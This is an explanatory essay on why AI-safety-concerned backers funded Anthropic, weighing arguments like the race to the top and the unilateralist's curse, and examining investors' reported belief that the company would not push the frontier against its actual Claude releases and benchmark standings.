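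The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Shultz wrote that many of its newly rich employees were effective altruists, either openly or "hiding in plain sight", or were at least curious about the movement. He gave no number, and the claim that some were hiding is hard to disprove, since people hiding their views would also deny it. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, which suggests that many of the newer staff joined for other reasons.

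## Why did people worried about AI fund another company building it?

Most of Anthropic's early backers agreed with its founders that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but still funded another company to build it. The case for funding it rests on four premises: some safety research needs large models, powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company can raise the industry's standards, and a stake in that company earns money for safety work. Different people contributed these premises, and some wrote theirs down only years later.

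### Safety research on large models

The founders described their plan about a year after starting the company, in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute. Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused research bet" by a small group who already agreed with each other. The group had been making the same bet inside OpenAI and decided it would go better in an organisation that did nothing else. Dario Amodei compared large models to the office and the computer cluster. He said that a new model is blank and probably unsafe, and that the research people do on top of it is what matters.

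He also argued that small models were not enough, because particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, even though their errors in predicting text shrink smoothly. A model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, always failed to add a pair of three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70% or 80% of the time. Amodei thought that AI close to human level might change just as abruptly, and that researchers could study such jumps in existing models. Daniela added that bigger models fail in different ways. A small model that can't answer a question tends to ramble, while a larger one may give a plausible but false answer, and the error shows only when someone rewords the question.

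Anthropic made the argument more fully in *Core Views*. The most serious problems may arise only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which an AI system helps train a model to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, nobody will be able to show this convincingly without using them. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because some of the research involves retraining the model or looking inside it.

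Anthropic also planned for the worst case. If making advanced AI safe proved practically impossible, the company would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could stop the technology. This plan would make Anthropic worth backing even for a pessimist, provided its managers would raise an alarm that could destroy their own business.

This is a good argument for training large models but a weaker one for starting a company. The same people could have done the research at OpenAI or DeepMind if managers there had let them, though their experience at OpenAI gave them reason to doubt that would happen. The argument is weaker still as a case for selling the models. Anthropic conceded that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described its task as a balancing act. The research and the product are also hard to separate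 because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to sell.

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and independent researcher, found *Core Views* "awfully unpersuasive on AI risk". He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that Anthropic had not discussed them. He thought Anthropic needed to explain how it would resist those incentives, if it meant to.

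### Was it coming anyway?

In the 2022 interview, Dario Amodei listed large language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google and said there were others of that size in China, South Korea and Israel. "It seems like everyone has one nowadays," he said. If so, one more laboratory with a similar model would make little difference to the pace of AI, and there would be little reason to oppose a careful one.

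Amodei's team had done much to create this situation by building GPT-3. But Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that even after GPT-3, other companies and investors did not fully commit their money to larger models until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Google's leaders had rejected an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT's release. In 2021, large models were certainly coming, but it was still unclear how quickly.

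Tallinn has said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he and his fellow investors had stayed out, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. On this view, refusing to invest would have left the same company with owners less sympathetic to his concerns about AI.

There is some evidence against Tallinn's claim. Anj Midha, another early investor, recalls that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down because they didn't know what GPT-3 was, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*. This is a second-hand summary of one man's recollection, and founders need only a few firms to agree. Still, a 95% refusal rate suggests that the money was not easy to raise. The stronger part of Tallinn's claim is probably that the founders could have raised it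 eventually, with more effort and some delay.

Some defenders also argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who don't worry, and any slowdown is small by comparison. This is persuasive when a single engineer is choosing between existing employers, but less so when someone is founding a new company, which adds another competitor in building the technology.

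### A race to the top

Amodei's theory of a race to the top among AI companies seems to have developed gradually. *Core Views* does not use the phrase, but it does contain parts of the theory. Anthropic wrote there that research was not enough, and that it also mattered to have an organisation that could quickly put new safety methods into real systems. It thought that if safer models were also more useful to customers, other developers might invest more in safety. It also promised to make commitments that outsiders could check.

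By 2024 the theory was known as a race to the top. Dario Amodei told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competed could start one on safety. He hoped Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would put pressure on rivals to adopt similar policies, which governments would eventually turn into law. He denied that he was casting Anthropic as the good guys, and said he wanted an industry in which "everyone can be the good guy".

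The theory works only if rivals care what Anthropic does, which requires Anthropic to be commercially important. It is also hard to test. Other companies adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Matuschak complained in 2023 that Anthropic hadn't explained why other laboratories would take notice of its safety work. Investors in 2021 had even less evidence, because the company had no product and rivals had nothing to copy.

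### Tallinn's bet

Tallinn argues that founders can raise the money elsewhere, and he gives two other reasons for investing in AI to pay for safety work. He says that how much he can give depends on his wealth, and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly.

The second reason makes the investment a kind of hedge. If AI had stalled after 2021, Anthropic's shares would have been worth little, but there would also have been less need to spend money on safety. If AI advanced quickly, the shares would pay for safety work when the world was short of it. Property or government bonds wouldn't have provided this hedge.

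Investing in an AI company is a poor hedge against the dangers of AI if it makes them more likely, which it may do by making AI arrive sooner. Tallinn accepts this, and agreed with a critic that the safety work he had paid for might not make up for the extra competition. He said that uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm often comes up when his fund debates what to support. He has also said that a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him.

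Another argument in favour was based on how little the world spends on AI safety. In the discussion under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one commenter put spending on safety at $0.1 billion and on making AI more capable at $200 billion. A company that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. Someone replied that safety is by far the harder problem, so extra money buys less progress, and that safety researchers usually have no plan for stopping their discoveries from making AI more capable too. The calculation also depends on the company splitting its effort evenly, which seems unlikely for a business with customers.

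### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, when he recalls the company being valued at $1 billion. By the time Anthropic went public, it was worth more than a thousand times that, though each early share had gained less because the company had issued many new ones.

Dai did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He thought the company had invited a number of people from effective altruism and neighbouring circles to invest partly to gain their implicit endorsement. He also considered whether it wanted them to hold it to account, but as he remembers the offer, small investors would have bought in through a shared vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying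 about AI. Anthropic told him this arrangement was common among technology start-ups, and he believes that is true.

His account is from memory, but he has told it since 2023, well before most of the rise in the company's value. He says he formed his view of Dario Amodei's ideas on safety from a private Amodei document, "The Big Blob of Compute", and felt it would be bad manners to discuss it in public earlier.

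Another commenter doubted that investing while announcing his disapproval would have worked for Dai, because companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds, and because anyone holding the shares would lose a fortune by campaigning for rules that hurt the company. Dai gave the same worry about bias as one of his reasons for not investing. The commenter added that Anthropic attracted much of its early talent because people concerned with safety seemed to vouch for it. Tallinn thinks pointing to sympathetic investors plausibly helped with recruiting at first, though he isn't sure. If it did, the endorsement, which venture capitalists could not have supplied, may have mattered more than the money.

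Tallinn cited Dai's refusal when he conceded that his critics had a fair point from the perspective of functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. Suppose a new laboratory needs $100 million and ten worried investors have $20 million each. Each of them can see that the other nine will put in $180 million, so his refusal alone would not stop the laboratory, and he may as well invest and give the profits to safety work. All ten invest for this reason, but if all ten had refused, the laboratory would not have opened.

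If a venture capital firm with $100 million and no such worries is also willing to invest, the laboratory opens whatever the ten do, and by refusing they only lose the profits. So Tallinn's concession weakens his case less than it seems to, as long as he is right that other money was available. If Midha's 21 refusals are a better guide to whether it was, the concession weakens his case a good deal.

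Dai himself rejects the argument from decision theory. He thinks hardly anyone reasons enough like him for their choices to be linked to his, perhaps only copies of himself in other universes. Tallinn maintained that he and Dai plausibly belong to the same group. But the case against investing does not depend on the theory, because a well-known investor who publicly refuses and gives his reasons can discourage other investors and recruits.

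### The unilateralist's curse

A decision like this can also be distrusted for a more general reason, even when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates how good the step would be and takes it if the estimate is positive. The step happens if even one of them takes it, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them.

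Suppose that founding an AI laboratory has a value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each group that could found one estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group wrongly favours the project when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that five independent groups all decide against it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten groups, the figure is 82%. This happens even though no group is selfish or biased and the estimates are correct on average.

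The groups can reduce this risk by sharing their estimates. If all five acted on the average of their estimates, they would make the mistake only about 1% of the time. With a majority vote, they would make it about 3% of the time. Groups that can't talk to each other should require stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four such groups should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

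Anthropic fits this model only in part, because the estimates were not independent. Its seven founders had worked together for years and were, in Daniela Amodei's words, "highly aligned around a very coherent vision". The funders also conferred. One critic has written that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, advised Dustin Moskovitz to invest. Such discussions reduce the number of separate chances to make the mistake, which in the example would lower the risk from 58% towards 16%. Lowering it further to 1% requires people who have reached their own judgements and can change the outcome. Tallinn did seek out doubters. He says he worried about signalling approval and discussed this on a call with "nate & eliezer", evidently Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic people in the field. But neither they nor Dai could stop the project, like the cautious groups in the model.

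In the model, the step also has the same value whoever takes it, and all that matters is whether anyone does. Anthropic's backers would have denied both, because they thought the company would behave better than others, and several others were already building large models. The curse therefore fits the series of laboratories better than it fits Anthropic alone. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each time, one group confident that it would be careful was enough to add another competitor.

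Bostrom and colleagues describe an uncomfortably similar historical case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His argument that the bomb was coming anyway was reasonable at the time, but acting on it helped to bring the bomb about.

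Acting alone is not always a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, who did a great deal of good by defying their contemporaries, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed their advice. One commenter on the essay thought the curse was still a special problem for effective altruists, because the model assumes that everyone is aiming at the same good. That is rarely true of society at large but roughly true of a movement whose members joined because they already agreed on what that good was.

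### What decides the answer

Nearly all of these arguments depend on how much Anthropic would speed up other AI companies. If OpenAI and Google were already going as fast as they could, adding Anthropic did almost no harm, and even modest research, influence and donations would make it worth backing. If they would respond to a new competitor by spending more and testing less, those benefits would have to outweigh the lost preparation time. Suppose the benefits are worth three extra months of preparation for dangerous AI. Anthropic does good if it brings such AI forward by one month and harm if it brings it forward by six, and nobody in 2021 could have confidently predicted which would happen.

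A few people doubt that the lost time did any harm. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's trustees, has described an argument about "hardware overhang" that was common at OpenAI. If developers hold back while chips improve, somebody can later make a sudden leap by using all the computing power that has become available, so it may be safer to advance early and gradually. Looking back, he guesses that this effect was real, and larger than the benefit of the extra safety work that a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that buying chips in bulk leads manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling increases the computing power available for a later leap.

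Anthropic's restraint at the frontier mattered a great deal to anyone who thought speeding up AI was harmful. Safety research requires a company to train strong models but, at least in principle, not to release them, and much of the pressure on rivals comes from releases. A laboratory that trained models as good as anyone's but never released the best one could get most of the research benefit with much less of the harm. In the example above, restraint might keep the speedup to one month instead of six. A backer who expected such restraint could support Anthropic without settling whether AI was inevitable or whether rivals would copy its safety practices.

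Holding back from the frontier would have weakened the other arguments for backing Anthropic. A developer that always waits for someone else to go first earns less, so its shareholders have less to give away, and competitors have less reason to imitate it. Amodei's later defence of being in the lead depends on that influence over competitors. Holding back would still have looked good to a backer who cared mainly about the research, since the research argument had the best support in 2021 and depended least on what Anthropic sold.

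## What were early backers told about pushing the frontier?

Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's Series A, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who sometimes shared ideas with the company, have both said that private conversations with Dario Amodei left them believing Anthropic would not push the frontier with its releases. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive and Series B investor, reportedly believed the same. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, says he never got that impression.

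Most of this came out in March 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Anthropic had just released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as ahead of its peers, and people were arguing about whether the company had once said it wouldn't push the frontier.

| Whose understanding | When he formed it | When it became public | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz, Series A investor | Unknown | By March 2024 | Moskovitz himself, in a post that survives only in quotation |
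| Gwern, writer | Late October 2022 | March 2024 | Gwern himself |
| Singh, Series B investor | Unknown | Late 2025 | The critic Mikhail Samin, from unnamed sources |
| Hubinger, Anthropic employee | Before he joined in 2023 | March 2024 | Hubinger himself |

### Moskovitz's statement

Moskovitz's post is no longer online, and the best surviving record of it is a phrase that others quoted. According to the June 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A commenter on another post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, quotes the same words preceded by "commitment".

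The quotation is probably accurate. One forum writer says he saw the original before it disappeared, and Gwern referred to it publicly at the time. *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Mowshowitz, 2024) also describes Anthropic's employees responding to it. But the quotation records what Moskovitz believed after talking to Amodei, and nobody has published Amodei's own words.

The phrase "with a launch" limits the commitment to releases, so Anthropic could train whatever it liked in private. The word "meaningfully" allows small advances, and nobody has said how large an advance would count. If the best public model scores 80 on some test, releasing one that scores 90 would clearly break the commitment, but releasing one that scores 82 might not.

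The date of the conversation is also missing. Someone on the forum asked whether it took place before or after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the question is still open. If Moskovitz heard this before May 2021, it may have helped persuade him to invest. If he heard it in 2022 or 2023, he already owned the shares, so it could only have affected how much he trusted and supported the company afterwards.

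### Gwern's conversation in October 2022

Gwern's account is the most detailed of the three and the only one with a definite date. He says he talked to Amodei in late October 2022 and that they discussed Anthropic's approach to scaling "at some length". He came away thinking that Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give outsiders access only to "second-best models". As he understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to release something better before catching up, so that it could remain competitive without contributing to a race.

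This rule is stricter than the one Moskovitz described. A model that scores 82 when the best public model scores 80 is not second-best, however small the difference. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude had followed the rule. For a long time, Claude 2 could handle longer texts than any other decent model, but he considered it substantially weaker than GPT-4.

Gwern wrote this about 17 months after the conversation, and after reading Moskovitz's statement. He called it the same impression "everyone else seems to have", so other people's accounts may have influenced his memory. But his version includes details that Moskovitz's phrase doesn't, such as the plan to train frontier models privately and wait for a rival, which suggests he wasn't simply repeating it. He described a policy, and it isn't clear that he considered it a commitment to himself or anyone else.

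Both of Anthropic's early funding rounds had closed by October 2022, so the conversation can't show what investors heard before they invested. It does suggest that Amodei still talked this way about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One commenter, going by public information, thought Anthropic had intended not to push the frontier much until about mid-2022, and that this had changed by early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. If Gwern remembers correctly, the intention lasted a little past mid-2022.

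Gwern concluded that he should have read the Responsible Scaling Policy more carefully. When someone asked whether he would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic, he said the company had little need of them but that he would probably stop for a while. Evidently he had been willing to help partly because of what he thought the policy was.

### Singh's reported understanding

The evidence about Singh is much weaker. Samin reported that Singh had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz, and said that as far as he knew nobody had published this before. He gave no source, date or wording. He said that he was protecting his sources and that he had seen documents supporting some of his unpublished information, but he did not say whether they supported this claim.

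If it could be confirmed, Samin's claim would be important because it would mean that investors in both early rounds had the same understanding, since FTX and its executives supplied most of the Series B. Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said similar things to prospective employees and other philanthropic investors, also anonymous, some of whom now think Amodei went back on his word. Samin was arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy, so he had more reason to look for evidence against it than in its favour. But he said he was unsure whether Gwern had heard a commitment, which slightly weakened his own case and is a small reason to trust his reporting.

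The accounts also leave out Jaan Tallinn, who led the Series A. It would be at least as useful to know what he was told as what Singh was told.

### Hubinger and other employees

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, which looks for weaknesses in the company's methods for making AI do what people intend. He says that when he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before joining, he never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. In his account, the strategy was "more amorphous than that". Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would try to improve their capabilities for the sake of safety research.

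In the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Hubinger added that he had been closely involved in the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed and had talked regularly to its senior staff. He could remember hearing of the supposed commitment only once before Claude 3, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another person outside the company. He thought an honest miscommunication had spread through a "game of telephone".

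This is good evidence that the understanding wasn't common knowledge, even among people who followed Anthropic closely. It is much weaker evidence about what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern, because Hubinger wasn't part of those conversations. Both say their understanding came from Amodei himself, so they may have misunderstood him, but not because the message was distorted in a game of telephone.

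Another commenter replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently said the idea was widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined, and privately sent him the employee's exact words. Hubinger answered that he already knew about this and that the commenter had misdescribed it. In his view, the employee meant general thoughts about when to release models, which had always been clearly different from a commitment. Readers can't judge who was right without seeing the message. Someone else, who had talked to more of the people involved, offered to bet that Hubinger's explanation was wrong.

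Several other employees have given accounts that fall between Gwern's and Hubinger's. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Zac Hatfield-Dodds as saying that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". When a forum writer brought up Moskovitz's belief at a social event, some of the employees there said that staying off the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been one of the company's "de facto strategic priorities" a couple of years earlier. They agreed that Moskovitz's belief was odd and couldn't explain it.

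Mowshowitz looked into this in June 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. He found that Anthropic had clearly said it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a downside, but did not seem to have made any hard promises. By then its employees were consistently saying that they were sorry about the impression people had got, but that the company had never promised this. In the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, someone else reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and the company said no. That answer settles what the policy was in 2024, but it may have been different in 2022.

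Some people doubt the testimony because such a commitment would be hard to keep. Under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one commenter called it "really implausible" that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars from investors would hold back from advancing its field for long. Another agreed, and concluded that Anthropic probably hadn't promised to. But people do make commitments they later find they can't keep, so the difficulty is a better reason to think the backers should have been sceptical than to think Amodei never made one. The argument also relies on hindsight, because, as a third commenter pointed out, Anthropic started before the excitement over ChatGPT, when a full commercial race did not seem inevitable.

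### What Anthropic said publicly

Anthropic's public statements set no firm limit on what it would release. In its May 2021 Series A announcement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, the company said it wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. The announcement did not mention waiting for competitors to go first.

The closest thing to a public version of the understanding is Dario Amodei's account on the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022, which critics often quote. He said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build models "way bigger" than other organisations were building, and shouldn't try to increase the excitement about giant models. He said it should build what it needed for safety research, using models "reasonably close to state of the art".

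These remarks are in some ways stricter than what Gwern says he heard seven months later. In the interview Amodei was talking about which models to build, while Gwern understood that Anthropic might train models beyond the frontier as long as it kept the best ones private. But "way bigger" doesn't rule out somewhat bigger models, and Amodei didn't say that a competitor would always have to release its model first. He also said "I think" when describing what the company should do, which fits a plan better than a rule.

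Anthropic returned to the subject in March 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Critics have focused on this sentence and put it in a song. In context, Anthropic was explaining why it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable. Keeping research secret is different from holding back products, though a reader could reasonably expect a company with this wish to be cautious about both.

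The passage on Claude is more relevant because it concerns a real decision to delay a release. Anthropic said it was deploying its first Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". This implies that Claude had been ahead of the public frontier and that other companies had since caught up, at least partly. Claude could still have been slightly ahead when Anthropic released it, which would fit Moskovitz's "meaningfully" but break Gwern's "second-best" rule.

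In the same document, Anthropic also warned that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers with only systems "far behind the frontier", greatly slowing research it considered vital. Anthropic therefore ruled out staying far behind and discouraged racing ahead, but the document didn't specify where between the two the company intended to be.

Amodei was more specific later in 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it hadn't caused the big acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. Once the situation had changed, he said, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". The interview shows that by 2023 Amodei was willing to say in public that Anthropic meant to keep up with the leaders. Some defenders cite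 it as proof that the company was open about its plans all along, but he was describing a response to changed conditions, which suggests that Anthropic had behaved differently before.

The company now explains its purpose without mentioning any such restraint. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had "sought to create a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

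### What Anthropic told later investors

In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's pitch deck for its third funding round, the Series C. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces part of the report. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a "frontier model", provisionally named Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. This would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months, about 1.4 times the $704 million that the early backers had invested in total.

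In the deck, Anthropic estimated that training the model would take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly thirty times as many as GPT-3. It said that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also said it believed that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", a sentence critics have quoted ever since.

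To many readers, the deck sounded like a plan to win a race. Gwern disagreed, because the deck talks about training the best models and he had understood Anthropic to be limiting only what it released. He imagined a market in which Anthropic and one other company had better models than they had released. A newcomer might spend $10 billion training a model to compete with the public ones. The two leaders could then bankrupt it by cutting their prices or releasing their better models, and knowing this, nobody would try. Anthropic could therefore be too far ahead for others to catch up while offering the public only the second-best model.

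Another commenter thought "anyone" might mean new companies such as the French start-up Mistral, not OpenAI. A critic found this a strange reading of a deck that asked investors for so much money, and assumed the word included everybody. The critic added that if Anthropic actually planned not to get meaningfully ahead, it had gone far beyond the usual exaggeration of start-ups raising money.

Critics also doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Someone replied that investors had accepted stranger terms from a start-up, evidently OpenAI, which raised tens of billions of dollars while warning them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors could therefore have accepted such a promise, though it doesn't appear in the published parts of Anthropic's deck.

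The deck fits Gwern's account better than it fits Amodei's public statements. Gwern had always understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier. In the 2022 interview, Amodei had said that Anthropic shouldn't try to build models much bigger than other companies' models. A year later, Anthropic was asking for a billion dollars to build one ten times more capable than anything available. Rivals would also have improved their models during those 18 months, which makes the contrast smaller. ChatGPT had also come out between the interview and the deck, so the deck may reflect a change of plan and can't show that Moskovitz or Gwern misheard what Amodei told them earlier.

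The AI Corner, a newsletter, offers paying subscribers an older and potentially more useful deck, which it says is the one from 2022 that persuaded FTX to lead Anthropic's Series B. According to the newsletter, Anthropic demonstrated demand by citing a waiting list of 2,500 companies for a product it hadn't built yet. If the deck is genuine, the Series B investors knew that Anthropic intended to sell its models and that they weren't funding a pure research laboratory. But this wouldn't show that they were told Anthropic would push the frontier, because a company can have thousands of customers without having the best model.

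### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic clearly preferred at first not to push the frontier. The company said publicly that it had held Claude back, Amodei spoke against racing, and even the employees who deny that Anthropic made a commitment mostly accept that it had this preference. It is almost as certain that Moskovitz, one of the most important early backers, believed the company had committed to not pushing the frontier.

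The exact rule is much less certain. Only Gwern gives a first-hand account of a policy of releasing second-best models and waiting for a competitor to go first, and he was recalling a conversation from well over a year before. Moskovitz's belief that there was a commitment also depends on his memory of what Amodei said. Both recall Amodei saying he would limit releases, but they disagree about whether Anthropic could release a model slightly better than its rivals' best. Anyone who combines their accounts into a single strict commitment is claiming more than either man said. Singh's understanding is an anonymous report and adds little until someone confirms it.

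No document made public so far contains either version of the rule. None shows that an investor made it a condition of investing, or that Amodei described it to an investor before taking the money. The complete 2022 deck might help, and so might messages or notes from the conversations with Moskovitz and Singh. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether Amodei gave some people a firmer assurance than others, or whether they heard the same cautious remarks and remembered them differently. Whether he made a promise depends partly on which of these happened.

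## Has Anthropic stayed behind the frontier?

Anyone can compare Anthropic's releases with rivals' models, whatever Amodei told people in private. Through 2023 the company mostly stayed behind the best public models. It roughly matched them with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and in November 2026 one of its models placed first in an independent ranking. Amodei now argues openly that Anthropic does more good at the frontier, although he has also started to delay some of the company's training and releases.

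### The first Claude and Claude 2

Anthropic kept the first Claude for safety research for most of a year, which is the best evidence that it once held a model back because of where the frontier was. ChatGPT came out during that time, and its success showed how much demand there was for chatbots, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular one.

The release in March 2023 is harder to interpret, because Claude may still have been slightly ahead of the best public models. At about the same time, an Anthropic employee reportedly said the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front. A commenter who repeated the remark thought it fitted badly with the release, unless Claude was ahead of public models but no better than some that other developers were keeping private. That was probably the case, because OpenAI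 had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after Anthropic said it was deploying Claude, so any lead Claude still had over public models was brief.

Claude 2 came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. Although it led in handling long texts, its release fits even Gwern's strict rule of offering the public only second-best models. A rule against leading in any respect would have been almost impossible to follow, since models have many abilities and developers make different trade-offs between them.

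### Claude 3 Opus

In its March 2024 announcement of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic described the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and wrote about how it would keep its safeguards up to date "as we push the boundaries of AI capabilities". It said it wanted to be at the frontier because a company there could best steer AI towards good outcomes. The announcement already contained much of the argument Amodei made in 2026.

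The announcement included a table comparing Opus with GPT-4. InfoQ (2024) picked out three of the results:

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 35.7% | 14.7 points |
| Basic mathematics | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 0.4 points |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. GPT-4 scored not far above that, while Opus scored well above it. On the other two tests, both models already scored highly and their scores were close.

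The comparison favored Claude because most of the GPT-4 scores were a year old. DailyAI's *Anthropic releases Claude 3 which beats GPT-4 in benchmarks* (2024) pointed out that they came from OpenAI's original technical report. OpenAI had since released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, to developers. Anthropic acknowledged in the model card, its technical description of Claude 3, that others had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo.

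A LessWrong user collected the published scores for each version of GPT-4. The November 2023 version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every test where both had scores. Nobody had published a GPQA result for Turbo, and the user thought Opus would probably still score higher on that test. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Opus, because engineers had tuned the prompts to improve Turbo's scores.

Another commenter tested both models on 267 of *The New York Times*'s Connections word puzzles, using three prompts for each puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next-best model 17.7. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, also preferred Turbo at first. Opus narrowly took first place in late March, and OpenAI regained it in April with an updated Turbo.

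Opus was therefore about as good as the best public model. It looks slightly better overall, and was probably better at one hard kind of question.

One critic thought Anthropic was in the wrong either way. If Opus didn't outperform its peers, the advertising was misleading, and if it did, the company had misled everyone who expected it not to push the frontier. Someone replied that Anthropic might have advanced the frontier slightly, or not at all, while creating a lot of hype. That description of the model seems about right. But hype can also encourage racing, because a company that announces it has overtaken OpenAI gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, even if the claim depends on year-old scores.

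### Which frontier?

People who disagreed about Opus were often comparing it with different models. Anthropic's own table shows a clear lead over GPT-4. A comparison with every model that outsiders could use in March 2024 would also include GPT-4 Turbo, leaving Opus with a small lead or none. It would still exclude Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced but not yet released. Anthropic left that model out of its main table for the same reason and compared it with Opus in the model card.

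Some defenders compared Opus with the models rivals probably had in private. One argued that Anthropic could release a model similar to OpenAI's from a year earlier and still stay behind the frontier, since OpenAI had kept building larger models and would no doubt release a better one soon. OpenAI may well have had a better model on the way, but comparing a release with rivals' private models is a poor test of restraint. Large developers nearly always have a stronger model coming, so almost any release would pass, and outsiders can't check what those developers have. The test also ignores that early backers cared about releases because they push competitors to move faster.

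Moskovitz and Gwern both described limits on what Anthropic would release, so the fairest test of the reported understanding is to compare Opus with other models the public could use. Opus fits Moskovitz's version, which allowed small advances, but is hard to reconcile with Gwern's, at least after it reached first place on Chatbot Arena.

### Later releases

After Opus, the case that Anthropic stayed behind the frontier gets steadily weaker. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Mowshowitz thought was clearly the best model available. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Claude 4 Advances Code Generation*, credited them with top results on coding tests and called this a tradition at Anthropic. Leading in coding probably speeds up AI development more than leading in most other skills, because developers use coding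 models to build the next models.

The overall lead still moved between companies. In November 2025 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.5 second, narrowly behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. That result could reflect a decision never to lead or an attempt to lead that narrowly failed.

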